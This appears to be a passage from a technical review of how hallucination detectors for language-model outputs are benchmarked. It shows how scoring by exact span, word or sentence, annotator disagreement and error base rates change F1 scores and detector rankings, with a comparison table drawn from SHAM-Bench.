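The unit that annotators label can also change which detector scores higher. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue that a score describes a detector and a benchmark together, not the detector alone. In the Harwick library summary, the last sentence is "Until then a van will lend books every day", and only "every day" is wrong. A detector that marks "will lend books every day" scores 0 if the marked words have to match the annotation exactly. Scored by word, it has an F1 of 0.57, because it found both wrong words but also marked three correct ones. Scored by sentence, it is entirely right. Belikova and Rykov give a similar example in which one prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00.

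People also disagree about where an error begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov compared individual annotators with the majority of the others on 154 answers to general questions. The average F1 was 0.65 by character but only 0.29 when the marked passages had to match exactly. A detector with a low exact-match score may therefore still have found the right error. Results for small units can also be combined into a verdict on a sentence or a summary, but a verdict on a whole summary can't be broken down into verdicts on its parts.

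Huang and Lane (2026) scored the same detectors by word and by sentence in *SHAM-Bench*, whereas *Mycelium* doesn't rank detectors by unit. They took passages that human annotators had marked as wrong in six datasets, and counted a sentence as wrong if it overlapped with a marked passage. The table gives F1 scores averaged over six tasks, and for the summaries in FaithBench alone.

| Detector | Six tasks, words | Six tasks, sentences | FaithBench, words | FaithBench, sentences |
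|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.498 | 0.691 | 0.387 | 0.493 |
| Llama 2 trained on RAGTruth | 0.518 | 0.638 | 0.323 | 0.349 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.482 | 0.638 | 0.307 | 0.363 |
| FAVA | 0.381 | 0.540 | 0.310 | 0.334 |
| PsiloQA | 0.239 | 0.484 | 0.225 | 0.389 |

The model trained on RAGTruth ranks first when scored by word, but GPT-5-mini ranks first when scored by sentence. On FaithBench, switching from word to sentence scoring moves PsiloQA from last of the five to second. PsiloQA tends to mark too much text, probably because 96% of its training examples contain errors. Word scoring penalizes every extra word it marks, while sentence scoring counts all the extra words in a sentence as one mistake at most.

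These changes come from the scoring level, not from how much text a detector reads at a time. The trained model also has an advantage on this benchmark because about 41% of the examples come from RAGTruth.

Detector scores also depend on how common errors are in the test data. In SHAM-Bench's summaries, the average share of wrong words ranges from 3% in RAGTruth to 47% in a set of very short news summaries by older models. PsiloQA had the highest sentence score of any detector on those news summaries, at 0.906. But 91% of the summaries contain an error, so a detector that flagged every sentence would have done about as well.
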